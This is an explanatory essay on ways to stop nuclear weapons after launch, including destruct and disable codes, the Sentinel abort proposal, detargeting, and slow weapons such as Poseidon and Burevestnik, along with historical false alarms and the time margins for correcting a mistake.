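A missile is easiest to destroy while its engines are burning. Explosives on the booster would be enough, as they are in test flights, and a transmitter near the launch site could set them off without a satellite. The missile would not yet have appeared on the other country's radar. But this boost phase lasts only a few minutes, and Frankel thought that detecting a remote launch, judging whether it was legitimate and sending the order could easily take longer.

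He therefore also wanted a way to destroy warheads in midcourse, when they are coasting high above the Earth. By then they have separated from the booster, so each re-entry vehicle needs its own means of destruction, which could be an added charge of ordinary explosive or the explosive already inside the warhead. The other country has probably seen the warheads on radar, and the owner should tell it at once where they are so that it can watch them being blown up.

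A government could fake this by setting off an explosion that looked convincing on radar but left the warhead intact and on course, and a country expecting treachery would consider that possibility. Frankel therefore proposed detonating the warhead at very low yield, so that its main thermonuclear stage did not ignite. Detectors in space would register X-rays from the right place, and the other side would know that the weapon had been destroyed.

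The nuclear explosion is the least attractive part of the design. A radio signal could set it off, and designers have spent decades limiting what can trigger a nuclear weapon. A 1963 treaty also bans nuclear explosions in space. Ordinary explosives, with immediate notice and an open line between the two governments, would provide weaker proof but be much easier to accept.

A cruise missile is simpler to stop, because the computer that steers it could turn it away from the target or crash it on command. Frankel also suggested that, since a cruise missile takes hours to arrive, its transmitter could wait before reporting the launch, to avoid revealing the bomber or submarine that fired it.

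### Guessing or stealing the codes

The destruct code in Frankel's system is a random string of 32 ones and zeros. There are about 4.3 billion such strings. A computer could broadcast all of them in seconds, so the safety of the system depends on limiting how many the missile will accept. If it accepts 100 tries, an enemy's chance of hitting the right one is

100 / 2³² = 100 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸,

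or about 2 in 100 million. Suppose that each of the 400 land-based missiles has its own code and the enemy gets 100 tries at every one. The chance of destroying even a single missile is then about 1 in 100,000. Longer codes would cost little. A 64-bit code would double the power needed, to about 24 watts, and make a lucky guess another four billion times less likely.

The limit on tries creates a problem that Frankel does not discuss. Anyone able to transmit on the right frequency could use up the tries with wrong codes, and the missile would then ignore the correct code. People who had launched a missile without authority would have a reason to do this. Some of Frankel's other precautions would make it harder. The owner could regularly change the frequency, the length of the message and the times at which the receiver is open, and keep them secret.

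Theft is a more serious danger than guessing. The owner has to replace the codes from time to time in case somebody has stolen them, and an eavesdropper might intercept the replacements. Frankel proposed encrypting them with a one-time pad, a random key that exists only at the missile field and the control center, so that an intercepted transmission would be useless without the key. Equipment at the field compares the new code with the key bit by bit, writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result to the center. If the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, the equipment sends 010011. The center compares 010011 with its copy of the key in the same way and recovers 011010.

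That does not protect against a spy who works in the control center. Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate, protected places and splitting each code so that no single center held all of it. The system could accept, say, any three of five pieces, so that losing one center would not mean losing the code.

He also observed that a spy at one missile field could get codes for only a small part of the arsenal. The land-based missiles are now in three main fields, so the spy might learn the codes for a third of them. With one warhead on each missile, that third would still carry less than a tenth of the roughly 1,770 deployed US warheads.

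### Whether a disable code answers Power

Since none of these precautions can rule out espionage, Frankel added a second code, the "disable code", which switches off a missile's destruct system so that the missile ignores the destruct code. Nobody can switch the system back on remotely. The control center could send the disable code after a legitimate launch, or even before the launch order if the president had irrevocably decided to attack.

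The system would stay on in peacetime. An enemy would have no authorized missiles in flight to destroy, so a spy who had stolen every code could do no harm with them yet. If the president later decided on war, the disable code would make the stolen codes worthless. This is a good answer to Power when the president is sure about a launch, provided that the disable code reaches the missiles.

A launch on warning is harder, because the president may not be sure the attack is real. Frankel would leave the destruct system on in that case, to allow about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was true. If the attack is real, an enemy with stolen codes could use those minutes to destroy the retaliating missiles in flight. If the president sends the disable code to prevent this and the warning turns out to be false, nobody can stop the missiles. Better cryptography could make the theft less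 likely, but the president would still have to choose between these two risks.

The disable code would therefore let a country guard against unauthorized launches without giving up much. The country has to leave its missiles vulnerable to a destruct signal in the situation that worried SAC if it also wants to guard against mistaken launches.

The disable code could also be stolen, and a rogue officer who had it could turn off the destruct system before launching. Frankel proposed keeping disable codes high in the chain of command, even when a president had passed launch codes further down. But then an officer who was legitimately authorized to launch and had lost contact with his superiors could not protect his missiles from stolen destruct codes.

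### RAND's order of priorities

NTI commissioned a 2003 RAND study of accidental and unauthorized launches. NTI's *Nunn and Turner Urge Presidents Bush and Putin to Address Nuclear Dangers* credits the study to David Mosher, Lowell Schwartz, David Howell and Lynn Davis. They examined ten options in detail, including destruct mechanisms.

They did not put it near the front. Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, would have begun consultations on destruct systems but deployed one, for use in midcourse, only after five to seven years. The immediate steps included pulling American submarines back from Russia and making a third of the silo-based missiles slower to launch. These needed no new equipment aboard a missile. If a missile takes hours to prepare, commanders have those hours to find a mistake, and there is no code for an enemy to steal. (They may also lose the missile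 in its silo if the attack is real.)

Mosher's preferred option, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), was to put sensors around each country's silos and send the readings to the other country. The system would give a false picture only if the heat, noise, motion and video sensors all failed or gave false readings at the same time. Such sensors would complement a destruct system, because a government that had just heard that one missile had been launched by accident could see for itself that the other silos were still closed.

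Mosher also distinguished between launches by a rogue commander or terrorist, launches caused by a training accident or malfunction, and launches that leaders order because of bad information. A destruct system could in principle help in all three cases, but it would work most simply after a malfunction, when nobody with codes is trying to defeat it and the government knows at once that it did not order the launch.

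### A proposal for the Sentinel missile

In September 2024 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, the chief executive of Amida Technology Solutions, revived the idea in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. They proposed that Sentinel, the program to replace the Minuteman III at an estimated cost of $140 billion, include a way to disarm warheads after launch. They argued that officials have "grossly underestimated" how well engineers can now protect a missile's hardware and software. Under their proposal, the missile would be able to receive an abort order but not transmit.

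Allen and Levin examine when an order to destroy an ICBM could reach it during its flight of about 30 minutes. A submarine-launched missile's flight lasts about half as long.

| Phase of flight | Length | Can a signal get through? | What an abort could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | About 5 minutes | Yes, from land, ships or satellites | Blow up the rocket or send it into outer space |
| Coasting in space | 20 to 25 minutes | Yes, from the ground or satellites | Disarm the warhead |
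| Re-entry | Most of the last minute | No, because hot, electrically charged gas around the vehicle blocks radio | Nothing new |
| Final descent | A few seconds | Probably only from satellites | Disarm the warhead |

A very slow link would be enough. Navigation satellites such as GPS transmit about 50 bits per second. At that rate, a 32-bit code takes about two-thirds of a second to send, and a 128-bit code takes about two and a half seconds. The satellite could repeat the longer code hundreds of times while the warhead was coasting, but perhaps only once in the final seconds.

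An abort that late might save a city but would come too late to calm the other government, which would have been watching the warhead for most of its flight. Radar also couldn't show that the warhead had been disarmed, which is why Frankel wanted an explosion. Allen and Levin say little about how the country under attack would know that the danger had passed. With a one-way link, even the country that launched the missile would get no confirmation from it.

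They propose loading the signals and codes just before launch, so that spies have less time to steal them. This would work well for a launch that the president ordered and then regretted. After an unauthorized launch, headquarters would need codes that the people at the missile might have loaded or changed themselves. Frankel's missiles avoid this problem because they routinely exchange codes with the control center, long before anyone tries to launch.

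Allen and Levin's plan also assumes that nobody has tampered with the electronics. A single complex at Sandia National Laboratories makes most of the US-produced microelectronics for nuclear weapons, and the article recommends newer ways to protect the supply chain. Power's "knowledge agents" might work in a factory as well as in a command post, and a flaw introduced in the factory could affect every missile.

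Such a link would be hard to reconcile with the planned Sentinel network. FOX6's *The Sentinel, a new nuclear missile in the US, is coming* quotes the program's manager, Charles Clegg, as saying that Sentinel will operate within a closed network, as Minuteman does, with extra security inside it and at its boundary. Clegg was discussing cybersecurity in general and did not address destruct systems, but a receiver that accepted commands from satellites would create a new way into the network from outside. Congress ordered another independent review of fail-safe measures in 2022. The review ended in 2024, and officials briefed Congress on it, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

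### Aiming missiles at the sea

A country can also change a missile's target before launch, so that an accidental launch does less harm. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Moscow that by 30 May they would stop aiming their strategic missiles at anyone in normal times. The US Air Force aimed its Minuteman III missiles at the open ocean.

Aiming Minuteman missiles at the sea by default needed no receiver in the missile and no codes that an enemy could use against it. If a malfunction launched one, the warhead would come down in the sea, and the other country's radar would show it heading there.

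Critics objected that either side could undo the change almost at once. Blair, Harold Feiveson and von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that missile commanders could reload the wartime targets within seconds. Seven years after the agreement, Nunn counted more than 2,000 American weapons that were ready to launch within minutes, so crews would have had to restore the targets in that time. Neither country could check the other's targets, because a target is only a set of numbers in a computer.

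The same three writers raised a worse problem. They reported that a Russian missile launched without a target would automatically switch back to its wartime one. If so, the agreement gave Americans no protection from an accidental Russian launch, which was the danger it seemed best suited to. (The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's account of the RAND seminar lists detargeting among the changes that had made Russia's forces less able to survive an attack. It is hard to see how, if Russia could reverse it in seconds.)

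Detargeting was unlikely to stop a deliberate launch. A rogue crew that could fire a missile might also be able to choose its target. If a false alarm led the president to order a launch, crews would load the wartime targets as part of carrying out that order.

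## The case for nuclear weapons carried by uncrewed aircraft, cruise missiles and torpedoes

A receiver on a ballistic missile would give a president about half an hour to change his mind. Uncrewed aircraft, cruise missiles and torpedoes can take hours or days to reach their targets, and some might be able to wait nearby for an order to attack. In theory, that leaves much more time to find and correct a mistake. But the governments that have built or planned such weapons mostly wanted them for other reasons, and some of those reasons count against giving anyone the means to recall the weapons.

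### What governments hope to gain

Russia's main stated reason for these weapons is American missile defense. In March 2018 Putin presented the Poseidon torpedo and the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile to parliament. Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, quotes his warning that American defenses would eventually "result in the complete devaluation of Russia's nuclear potential". Interceptors are designed to hit warheads falling from space, so a torpedo can pass beneath them, and a cruise missile with almost unlimited range can fly low and go around them.

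This is a worry about the future. James Mattis, then US defense secretary, said that Poseidon would not change the strategic balance, because Russian missiles could already reach American cities. The analyst Michael Kofman thought improving those missiles would have been "infinitely cheaper".

Weapons that are already at sea or in the air are also harder to destroy in a surprise attack. Horowitz and colleagues expect this to matter most to governments that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. These governments have the most to gain from automation, so they are likely to accept more of its risks.

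An uncrewed aircraft can stay in the air longer than a crewed one. According to Horowitz and colleagues, B-2 pilots have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. They think a drone refueled in the air could fly for several days, until it ran short of engine lubricant or something broke. Doubling an aircraft's endurance can more than double its time on patrol. If the patrol area is ten hours from base, a 40-hour aircraft can spend 20 hours there and an 80-hour aircraft can spend 60.

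This comparison slightly overstates the drone's advantage. The 80-hour flight was by Orion, a surveillance aircraft that carries far less than a bomber, and the record for a refueled aircraft, 64 days, belongs to a crewed Cessna 172. A government could maintain a permanent airborne alert without drones, as the Strategic Air Command did by sending up fresh crews, but drones would let it do so with fewer flights.

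Long patrols are useful for signaling too, since a government can keep a nuclear-armed drone near an opponent for days to show that it is serious. For a poorer nuclear power, drones might also be a cheap substitute for longer-range bombers, although Horowitz and colleagues warn that cheap drones would be easier to shoot down.

Finally, a ruler who fears a coup may want as few people as possible near the weapons. Automation lets a small group of trusted officials control the whole force. With no crew aboard, nobody can steal the weapon in flight or turn it on the capital, but nobody aboard can refuse a mistaken order either. Unauthorized use remains a danger, because the trusted officials and anyone who breaks into their network can now do more harm.

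### Poseidon

Poseidon is a torpedo about 24 meters long, powered by a small nuclear reactor. Most experts expect it to carry a warhead of about two megatons, according to Lemmer. Janes reported Russian state-media claims that it could reach 107 knots and that a "fully automated operating system" would let it evade any defenses. Sutton (2019), in *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, considers 70 knots more plausible, which is still faster than almost any other torpedo.

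On 29 October 2025 Putin announced a successful test of the torpedo. He said that a submarine had launched it and that its reactor had started and run "for a certain period of time" (Nilsen 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). That is a modest claim for a weapon with a supposed range of 10,000 kilometers, and it rests on Putin's word.

There is much better evidence that the program exists. By 2022 US intelligence had reported at least 11 trials, and satellite images had shown the launch tubes at the naval base in Severodvinsk. The first submarine built to carry Poseidon, the Khabarovsk, put to sea on 17 August 2026, six years after it was supposed to enter service. Nilsen's source for this was Russian military blogs, and neither the shipyard nor state media had announced it. Белкин (2026), in *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море*, reported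 it for the state outlet Vesti two days later but credited a magazine, so this was not really official confirmation.

Poseidon is apparently not yet in service. 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese report on an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that the test program was still under way in late October 2026. The experts Izvestia consulted expected the first torpedoes to go on duty before 2030.

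It is unknown whether Russia could stop a Poseidon after launch. Lemmer lists recall among the open questions and links it to another, how independently the torpedo operates. It might be a single-use weapon that heads straight for a programmed city without further contact, or it might roam the oceans for months, in regular contact with headquarters, until it receives an order to attack.

Sutton argues that Poseidon is much closer to an ordinary torpedo than to a vehicle that can roam. If it could roam, Russia could launch it from a pier and avoid the cost of an enormous submarine. A roaming vehicle would also need thrusters for maneuvering at low speed and a way to control its buoyancy, which seems to be missing from a leaked drawing of Poseidon, and it would have little use for a speed of 70 knots.

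The Russian analyst Dmitry Boltenkov, by contrast, told Izvestia that Poseidon could wait on duty, motionless in the ocean, and start when it received a signal, 凤凰网 reports. This fits long-standing rumors of a version called Skif, which would lie on the seabed. The two views are compatible if Skif is a separate model.

Boltenkov is not an official, though, and he was talking about starting the weapon. A torpedo that waits on the seabed for a signal must have a receiver, but that receiver may not work once the torpedo is moving fast at great depth. Russia would probably have to send a special ship to lift a Skif that it had not yet activated.

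In 2018 the Russian defense ministry said that Poseidon could attack aircraft carrier groups, which hints indirectly that the torpedo has a communications link. A carrier moving at 30 knots can travel more than 700 miles in a day, so a torpedo launched from far away would need to correct its aim. Lemmer points out that it could do so with updates sent over a link from headquarters, or without a link by listening for the ships with its own sonar. Either method could reveal the torpedo, and some analysts doubt that it can hit ships at all.

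### Burevestnik

Burevestnik can probably fly for days, which would make it the better candidate for a weapon that waits after launch. In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, Hecla and Kemp (2026) estimate that it is about 9.5 meters long by comparing it with a workbench, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck in Russian publicity videos of the factory. They also conclude that it flies slower than sound. Its engine is probably a turbojet in which a reactor heats the air, so it does not run out of fuel as an ordinary cruise missile does. In theory it could loiter, map an enemy's air defenses and then attack from an unexpected direction.

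General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. The average speed, about 930 kilometers an hour, agrees with Hecla and Kemp's conclusion. Norwegian officials confirmed a Russian test at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, and said that the missile flew "significantly longer than before". They gave no figures, so the distance and time come only from Gerasimov.

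The earlier record was poor. Hecla and Kemp cite reports of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020. In August 2019 an explosion killed at least five Russian nuclear scientists who were recovering a test missile. The explosion probably happened because the missile's reactor went out of control.

After Russia tested the Burevestnik in 2025, Putin said the country would move toward deploying it, according to Reuters' *Russia tested new nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile* (2025). In August 2026, two aircraft that track missile tests arrived at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya. An analyst told The Insider that this might mean another test was coming (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026), but the aircraft's arrival is not evidence that a missile was launched.

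The Arms Control Association notes that Putin also said the armed forces still had to decide how to use Burevestnik. That leaves open whether they would fire it straight at a target or keep it circling. People close to the Russian military have suggested that it can change its own route to avoid defenses. Russia does not appear to have said whether headquarters could change the route or call off the attack.

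Even with a good radio link, a nuclear-powered missile would be an awkward weapon to keep waiting. Hecla and Kemp estimate that its reactor runs at about 4.3 megawatts in cruise and that the engine releases more than 5 terabecquerels of radioactive gas per megawatt-hour. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) A day of circling would therefore release

4.3 megawatts × 24 hours × 5 terabecquerels per megawatt-hour ≈ 520 terabecquerels.

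Some of this gas, such as argon-41, decays within hours. But existing monitoring networks might detect part of it, which would reveal that a missile was in flight. A government would also have to explain to its neighbors and citizens why it was releasing the gas in peacetime.

A recalled bomber can land at a base, but a recalled Burevestnik would have to crash or ditch with a reactor and a nuclear warhead aboard, and the 2019 accident shows how dangerous the recovery can be. A leader would surely prefer that to destroying a city by mistake. But if the alarm were merely doubtful, he would be slower to launch the missile, and perhaps slower to bring it down, than he would be with a bomber.

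### Haeil and a bomber without pilots

North Korea's underwater drone, Haeil, is much slower than Poseidon. State media reported in March 2023 that one had cruised for 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 meters before its test warhead exploded. In April they reported that a second version had covered a simulated 1,000 kilometers in 71 hours, an average of about 14 kilometers an hour, or less than 8 knots. They announced a test of another version in January 2024. South Korea's military suspected that the North had exaggerated or made up at least some of this.

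At 14 kilometers an hour, a Haeil drone would take about a day and a half to travel from Wonsan, on North Korea's east coast, to the South Korean port of Busan. North Korea could discover a mistake in that time, but it doesn't seem to have said whether its operators could then contact the drone, or whether the drone could wait off a port for an order.

Horowitz and colleagues report that in 2012 a lieutenant general in the Russian air force said Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Such a bomber would be easier to recall than a torpedo or a cruise missile, because a reusable aircraft must be able to land. However, the general's remark did not describe the bomber's radios or what it would do if they failed. American generals have said they want people aboard their own new bomber, the B-21, when it carries nuclear weapons.

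### Earlier plans for missiles that wait

The United States considered nuclear-powered cruise missiles long before Russia announced one. In the late 1950s, engineers studied a nuclear engine for Snark, an American intercontinental cruise missile with a conventional jet engine. Hecla and Kemp report that the nuclear engine would have kept a Snark in the air for up to 200 hours at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, long enough to circle the world about five times.

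Project Pluto was more ambitious. In 1961 the Air Force wanted a missile that would fly at treetop height at three and a half times the speed of sound and drop nuclear weapons on a series of targets, some of them hours or even days apart. In popular accounts of the plan, the missile would first have circled over the ocean, out of reach of Soviet defenses, until somebody ordered it to attack.

The Pluto missile was meant to release its bombs one at a time, which would have made it an uncrewed launch platform. An order to stop could therefore have been useful even after the attack began. If the two governments had agreed to a truce after the missile had dropped three of its bombs, headquarters could still have spared the remaining targets, provided that the missile could receive the order.

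Engineers successfully ran a full-size Pluto engine on the ground, but the missile never flew, so nobody found out whether the idea would work. Hecla and Kemp attribute the end of both projects to Congress seeing no clear military purpose for nuclear propulsion, not to technical problems. By then the Air Force had ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour, and it cared more about speed than about being able to wait.

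The US Navy later put a two-way satellite link on a conventionally armed cruise missile, the Block IV Tomahawk, which entered service in 2004. Operators can switch it in flight to one of 15 targets stored in its memory or send it the coordinates of a new one. They can also have it circle over an area until they choose a target. The Tomahawk supports Frankel's view that such a receiver would reduce a cruise missile's range only slightly.

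No government appears to have said publicly that any of its nuclear cruise missiles has such a link. The US Navy retired its nuclear Tomahawks without giving them one. The US Air Force has released few details about the nuclear cruise missile that will replace the one on its B-52s, so it is unclear whether the new missile will have a link.

An air force has understandable reasons to treat conventional and nuclear missiles differently. An enemy who breaks into the link of a conventional Tomahawk can make the Navy lose a missile or, at worst, hit the wrong building. With a nuclear missile, he might disarm part of the deterrent, as General Power feared, or send a warhead to the wrong country. The Tomahawk's link also depends on satellites, which might not survive the start of a nuclear war. Its record in conventional wars shows that the equipment works, but is weak evidence that it would work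 when a president needed to stop a nuclear strike.

### Why a weapon that waits might be safer

The best argument for these weapons applies the logic of the 1958 fail-safe procedure to uncrewed vehicles. On an uncertain warning, a president could launch weapons that can loiter out of harm's way, withhold the order to attack, and recall the weapons if no enemy warheads land.

An uncrewed vehicle that circles until it receives an order to attack would have an advantage even over a ballistic missile fitted with a destruct system. Jamming, a broken antenna or a failed satellite could block the destruct command, and a missile launched by mistake would then continue to its target. The same failure would leave the uncrewed vehicle circling, because it would not attack without an order. If the president ordered the attack in error, a slow vehicle might still give him hours to cancel it.

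This argument is strongest for an aircraft that can land and that attacks only on a human order. It is weaker for Burevestnik, which cannot land, and it may not apply to Poseidon if Sutton is right that it is basically a torpedo. It applies to an ordinary cruise missile only briefly, because the missile runs out of fuel.

The vehicle must also be able to operate on its own while it waits. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that sophisticated loitering would require artificial intelligence along with sensors and other technology. They worried that algorithms could not yet reliably identify objects, plan a route without satellite navigation or withstand cyberattacks, and they recommended banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology was better understood. Algorithms have since become much better at the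 first two tasks. Cyberattacks remain a danger, and the danger is greater for a weapon that must stay able to receive orders.

A vehicle that attacked only when a person told it to would not be fully autonomous, so it could be compatible with the ban Hruby and Miller proposed. It could also be fairly simple, because flying in circles over empty ocean requires much less intelligence than finding a way through air defenses. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based automation, such as an airliner's autopilot, is often reliable in predictable conditions.

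The other side may fear that these weapons are meant for a first strike. Hecla and Kemp observe that a missile that can hide in radar clutter and strike at an exact time could be useful for one, even though Russian commentators call Burevestnik a weapon of revenge. Lemmer mentions an American naval officer who thought Russia could use Poseidon in a surprise attack on the naval bases at Norfolk or San Diego. A government that discovered such a weapon waiting off its coast could not tell whether its owner was being careful or preparing to attack.

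### A strike still under way when the talks begin

The long journey that gives leaders time to correct a mistake can also make a war harder to end. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots a Poseidon would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from near Bear Island, on the edge of the Barents Sea. The table uses their distances and adds two other speeds, one claimed by Russian state media and an illustrative one for a torpedo that slows down to make less noise, which Lemmer considers possible.

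| Launched from | Distance to New York | At 107 knots | At 70 knots | At 35 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bear Island | 4,000 miles | 37 hours | 57 hours | 114 hours |
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 miles | 27 hours | 41 hours | 83 hours |
| Near Bermuda | 750 miles | 7 hours | 11 hours | 21 hours |

These times are right only if the distances are in nautical miles, and they probably aren't. Bermuda is about 660 nautical miles, or 760 ordinary miles, from New York. If all three distances are in ordinary miles, a 70-knot torpedo would take about 36 hours from the Denmark Strait and 50 from Bear Island, which doesn't change the argument.

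Suppose Russia launches a Poseidon from the Denmark Strait during a nuclear war, and a day later both governments are ready to stop. The torpedo is still about 17 hours from New York by the original calculation. If Russia can't stop it, its negotiators can keep quiet, but then a two-megaton warhead will explode in New York Harbor after the ceasefire and the Americans will conclude that Russia tricked them. Or they can admit that the torpedo is coming and ask the Americans to hold their fire anyway.

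A ballistic missile doesn't cause this problem, because it lands before negotiations could begin. The damage may be just as terrible, but both sides know what has happened and can decide whether to keep fighting. If Russia had launched a slow weapon that nobody could recall, it might be unable to offer what the United States most wanted from a ceasefire.

Admitting that a Poseidon had been launched by mistake would have some value. Seventeen hours is enough to move many people away from the waterfront, and if Russia shared the torpedo's route, the US Navy could try to destroy it. Boltenkov thinks only certain torpedoes could catch a Poseidon, and only with extraordinary luck, but he was presumably assuming that Russia would not help. After a mistaken ballistic missile launch, a warning would leave about half an hour. A slow weapon therefore has some advantage even if nobody can stop it, provided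 that its owner admits the mistake quickly and the other side believes the admission.

Russia could shorten the torpedo's travel time by launching it closer to its target. From near Bermuda, it would arrive in about half a day or less, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that this is still a long time in a nuclear war. The submarine launching it would also have to come within reach of American coastal defenses first.

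Horowitz and colleagues accept that making the torpedo recallable would help, but they note that recall could fail, especially underwater, and that a receiver would give hackers a new way to attack the torpedo.

Poseidon's purpose makes recall even harder. Lemmer describes a war in which the United States has destroyed most of Russia's arsenal, disabled its satellites and killed its leaders, but a Poseidon might still be on its way to an American city. The torpedo can carry out that attack only if it needs no further orders, because the people who could send a go order would be dead.

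A government that wants revenge to be certain would therefore launch the torpedo with the order to attack already given. It could still fit a receiver so that surviving leaders could cancel the strike as part of a ceasefire. If the cancellation got through, this would meet the objection about ending a war. But if no message arrived, the torpedo would attack, as a ballistic missile does, so it would lose the main safety advantage of a weapon that waits for an order to attack.

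## Whether a mistake would be found in time

A slow torpedo or a circling aircraft might give its owner many hours to stop it, but those hours help only if somebody finds the mistake in time. Most of the evidence on how long it takes to find a mistake comes from false alarms, in which a warning system reported an attack that wasn't happening.

In a report published by the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980, about two a week, when American duty officers conferred about a detection that might threaten North America. If the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses such warnings, thought the threat might be real, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". That happened four times. The next step was a "missile attack conference", which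 would include the president, and nobody had ever convened one.

### How long the alarms lasted

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The more common account is that a technician loaded an exercise tape by mistake. A failed 46-cent chip caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, which popular accounts often confuse with the 1979 alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s.

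The most famous story from these alarms may date from either 1979 or 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second raising the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and the Arms Control Association to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and a chip that turned zeros into 2s could have produced 2,200 (though not 250). But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which were involved in the November alarm. Burr had earlier dated both the call and the tape to 1980.

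The best source on the timing of the November 1979 false alarm is a report by the defense secretary, Harold Brown, which Brzezinski's military assistant passed up to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown told Carter that officers noticed anomalies within a minute and judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) repeats the six-minute figure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* gives three minutes, and the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. These figures may measure different intervals, since the foundation also gives three minutes as how long the test data was on the live system.

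Sources also give different durations for the June alarms. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each lasted about three minutes. Budura's (1980) log for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *3/6 June False Indications*, shows that on 3 June the last conference closed roughly half an hour after the first threatening display. Officers had stopped believing in the attack long before then, but they were still looking for the source of the numbers.

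The two Russian cases are less well documented. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, said in later interviews that he decided after about five minutes that the alarm was false, but could not be sure until 23 minutes had passed. In January 1995 Russian radar mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from a submarine. Officers took about eight minutes to see that it was no threat, according to a 1997 article on missile alerts by Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel.

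| Alarm | Cause | Time until somebody judged it false |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 1962, United States | A test tape running at a radar station as a satellite came over the horizon | A few minutes, when the predicted time of impact passed |
| 9 November 1979, United States | Simulated attack on the live display | Less than 6 minutes (other accounts: 3 or 8) |
| 15 March 1980, United States | Soviet training launch with an unusual path | 5 minutes from the start of the conference |
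| 3 June 1980, United States | Failed chip | About 3 minutes; conference closed after about 30 |
| 6 June 1980, United States | The same chip | About 3 minutes |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from clouds | About 5 minutes; certain after 23 |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | Norwegian research rocket | About 8 minutes |

### What gave the errors away

In most of these cases somebody compared the alarm with a second source. In November 1979 NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and had detected nothing, and the warning satellites showed no launches. In June 1980 the satellites and one of the radars fed SAC and the Pentagon directly, so officers there could see that only NORAD's messages indicated an attack. The reported number of missiles also kept changing at random and differed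 between command posts. NORAD could not see the false numbers because it had no display of what its own computers were sending out.

The Soviet Union's second source in 1983 was much slower. Petrov's satellite had passed its checks, and under the procedures he should have reported an attack. He thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that he called the alarm false before he knew it was. He therefore took five minutes to make a good guess, and a more cautious officer might have waited for proof or followed the procedures.

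Comparing satellite and radar data can reveal a mistake only if just one of the two systems is wrong. Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers* that this check cannot catch an event that looks like a nuclear missile launch to both, such as the launch of a converted nuclear missile carrying a conventional warhead. He also describes a hypothetical case in which a Russian satellite sees flares near American missile fields and is then hit by debris. Its operators would have one alarming report, would be unable to repeat the observation, and would suspect sabotage.

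The alarm of March 1980 ended quickly because the missiles were real and officers soon learned where they had landed. One track had a range of possible impact points that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended once officers knew that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Officers would have had to wait much longer for an intercontinental missile to land.

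### The margin

Whether there is time to stop a weapon depends on the margin, which is the flight time minus the time everything else takes:

margin = flight time − (minutes to discover + minutes to decide + minutes to send the order and act on it)

All of these count from the launch. For a bomber, the flight time ends when the crew releases its weapons.

As an illustration, suppose that a government takes 10 minutes to discover its mistake and 5 to decide on a stop, and that sending the order and carrying it out takes 2 more. A land-based missile flies for about 30 minutes and a submarine missile for about half that, so if both carried an abort system, the margins would be

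land-based missile: 30 − (10 + 5 + 2) = 13 minutes

submarine missile: 15 − (10 + 5 + 2) = −2 minutes.

The order would destroy the land-based missile with 13 minutes to spare, but the submarine missile would already have hit its target.

The formula also gives the latest moment at which finding a mistake would still help. If deciding and acting together take 7 minutes, the mistake must be found at least 7 minutes before the flight ends. The times below for the bomber and the cruise missile are illustrative.

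| Weapon | Flight time | Latest useful discovery, counted from launch |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile with an abort system | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Land-based missile with an abort system | 30 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Cruise missile with a receiver | 3 hours | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| Crewed bomber | 8 hours | 7 hours 53 minutes |
| Nuclear torpedo with a receiver | A day or more | 23 hours 53 minutes or more |

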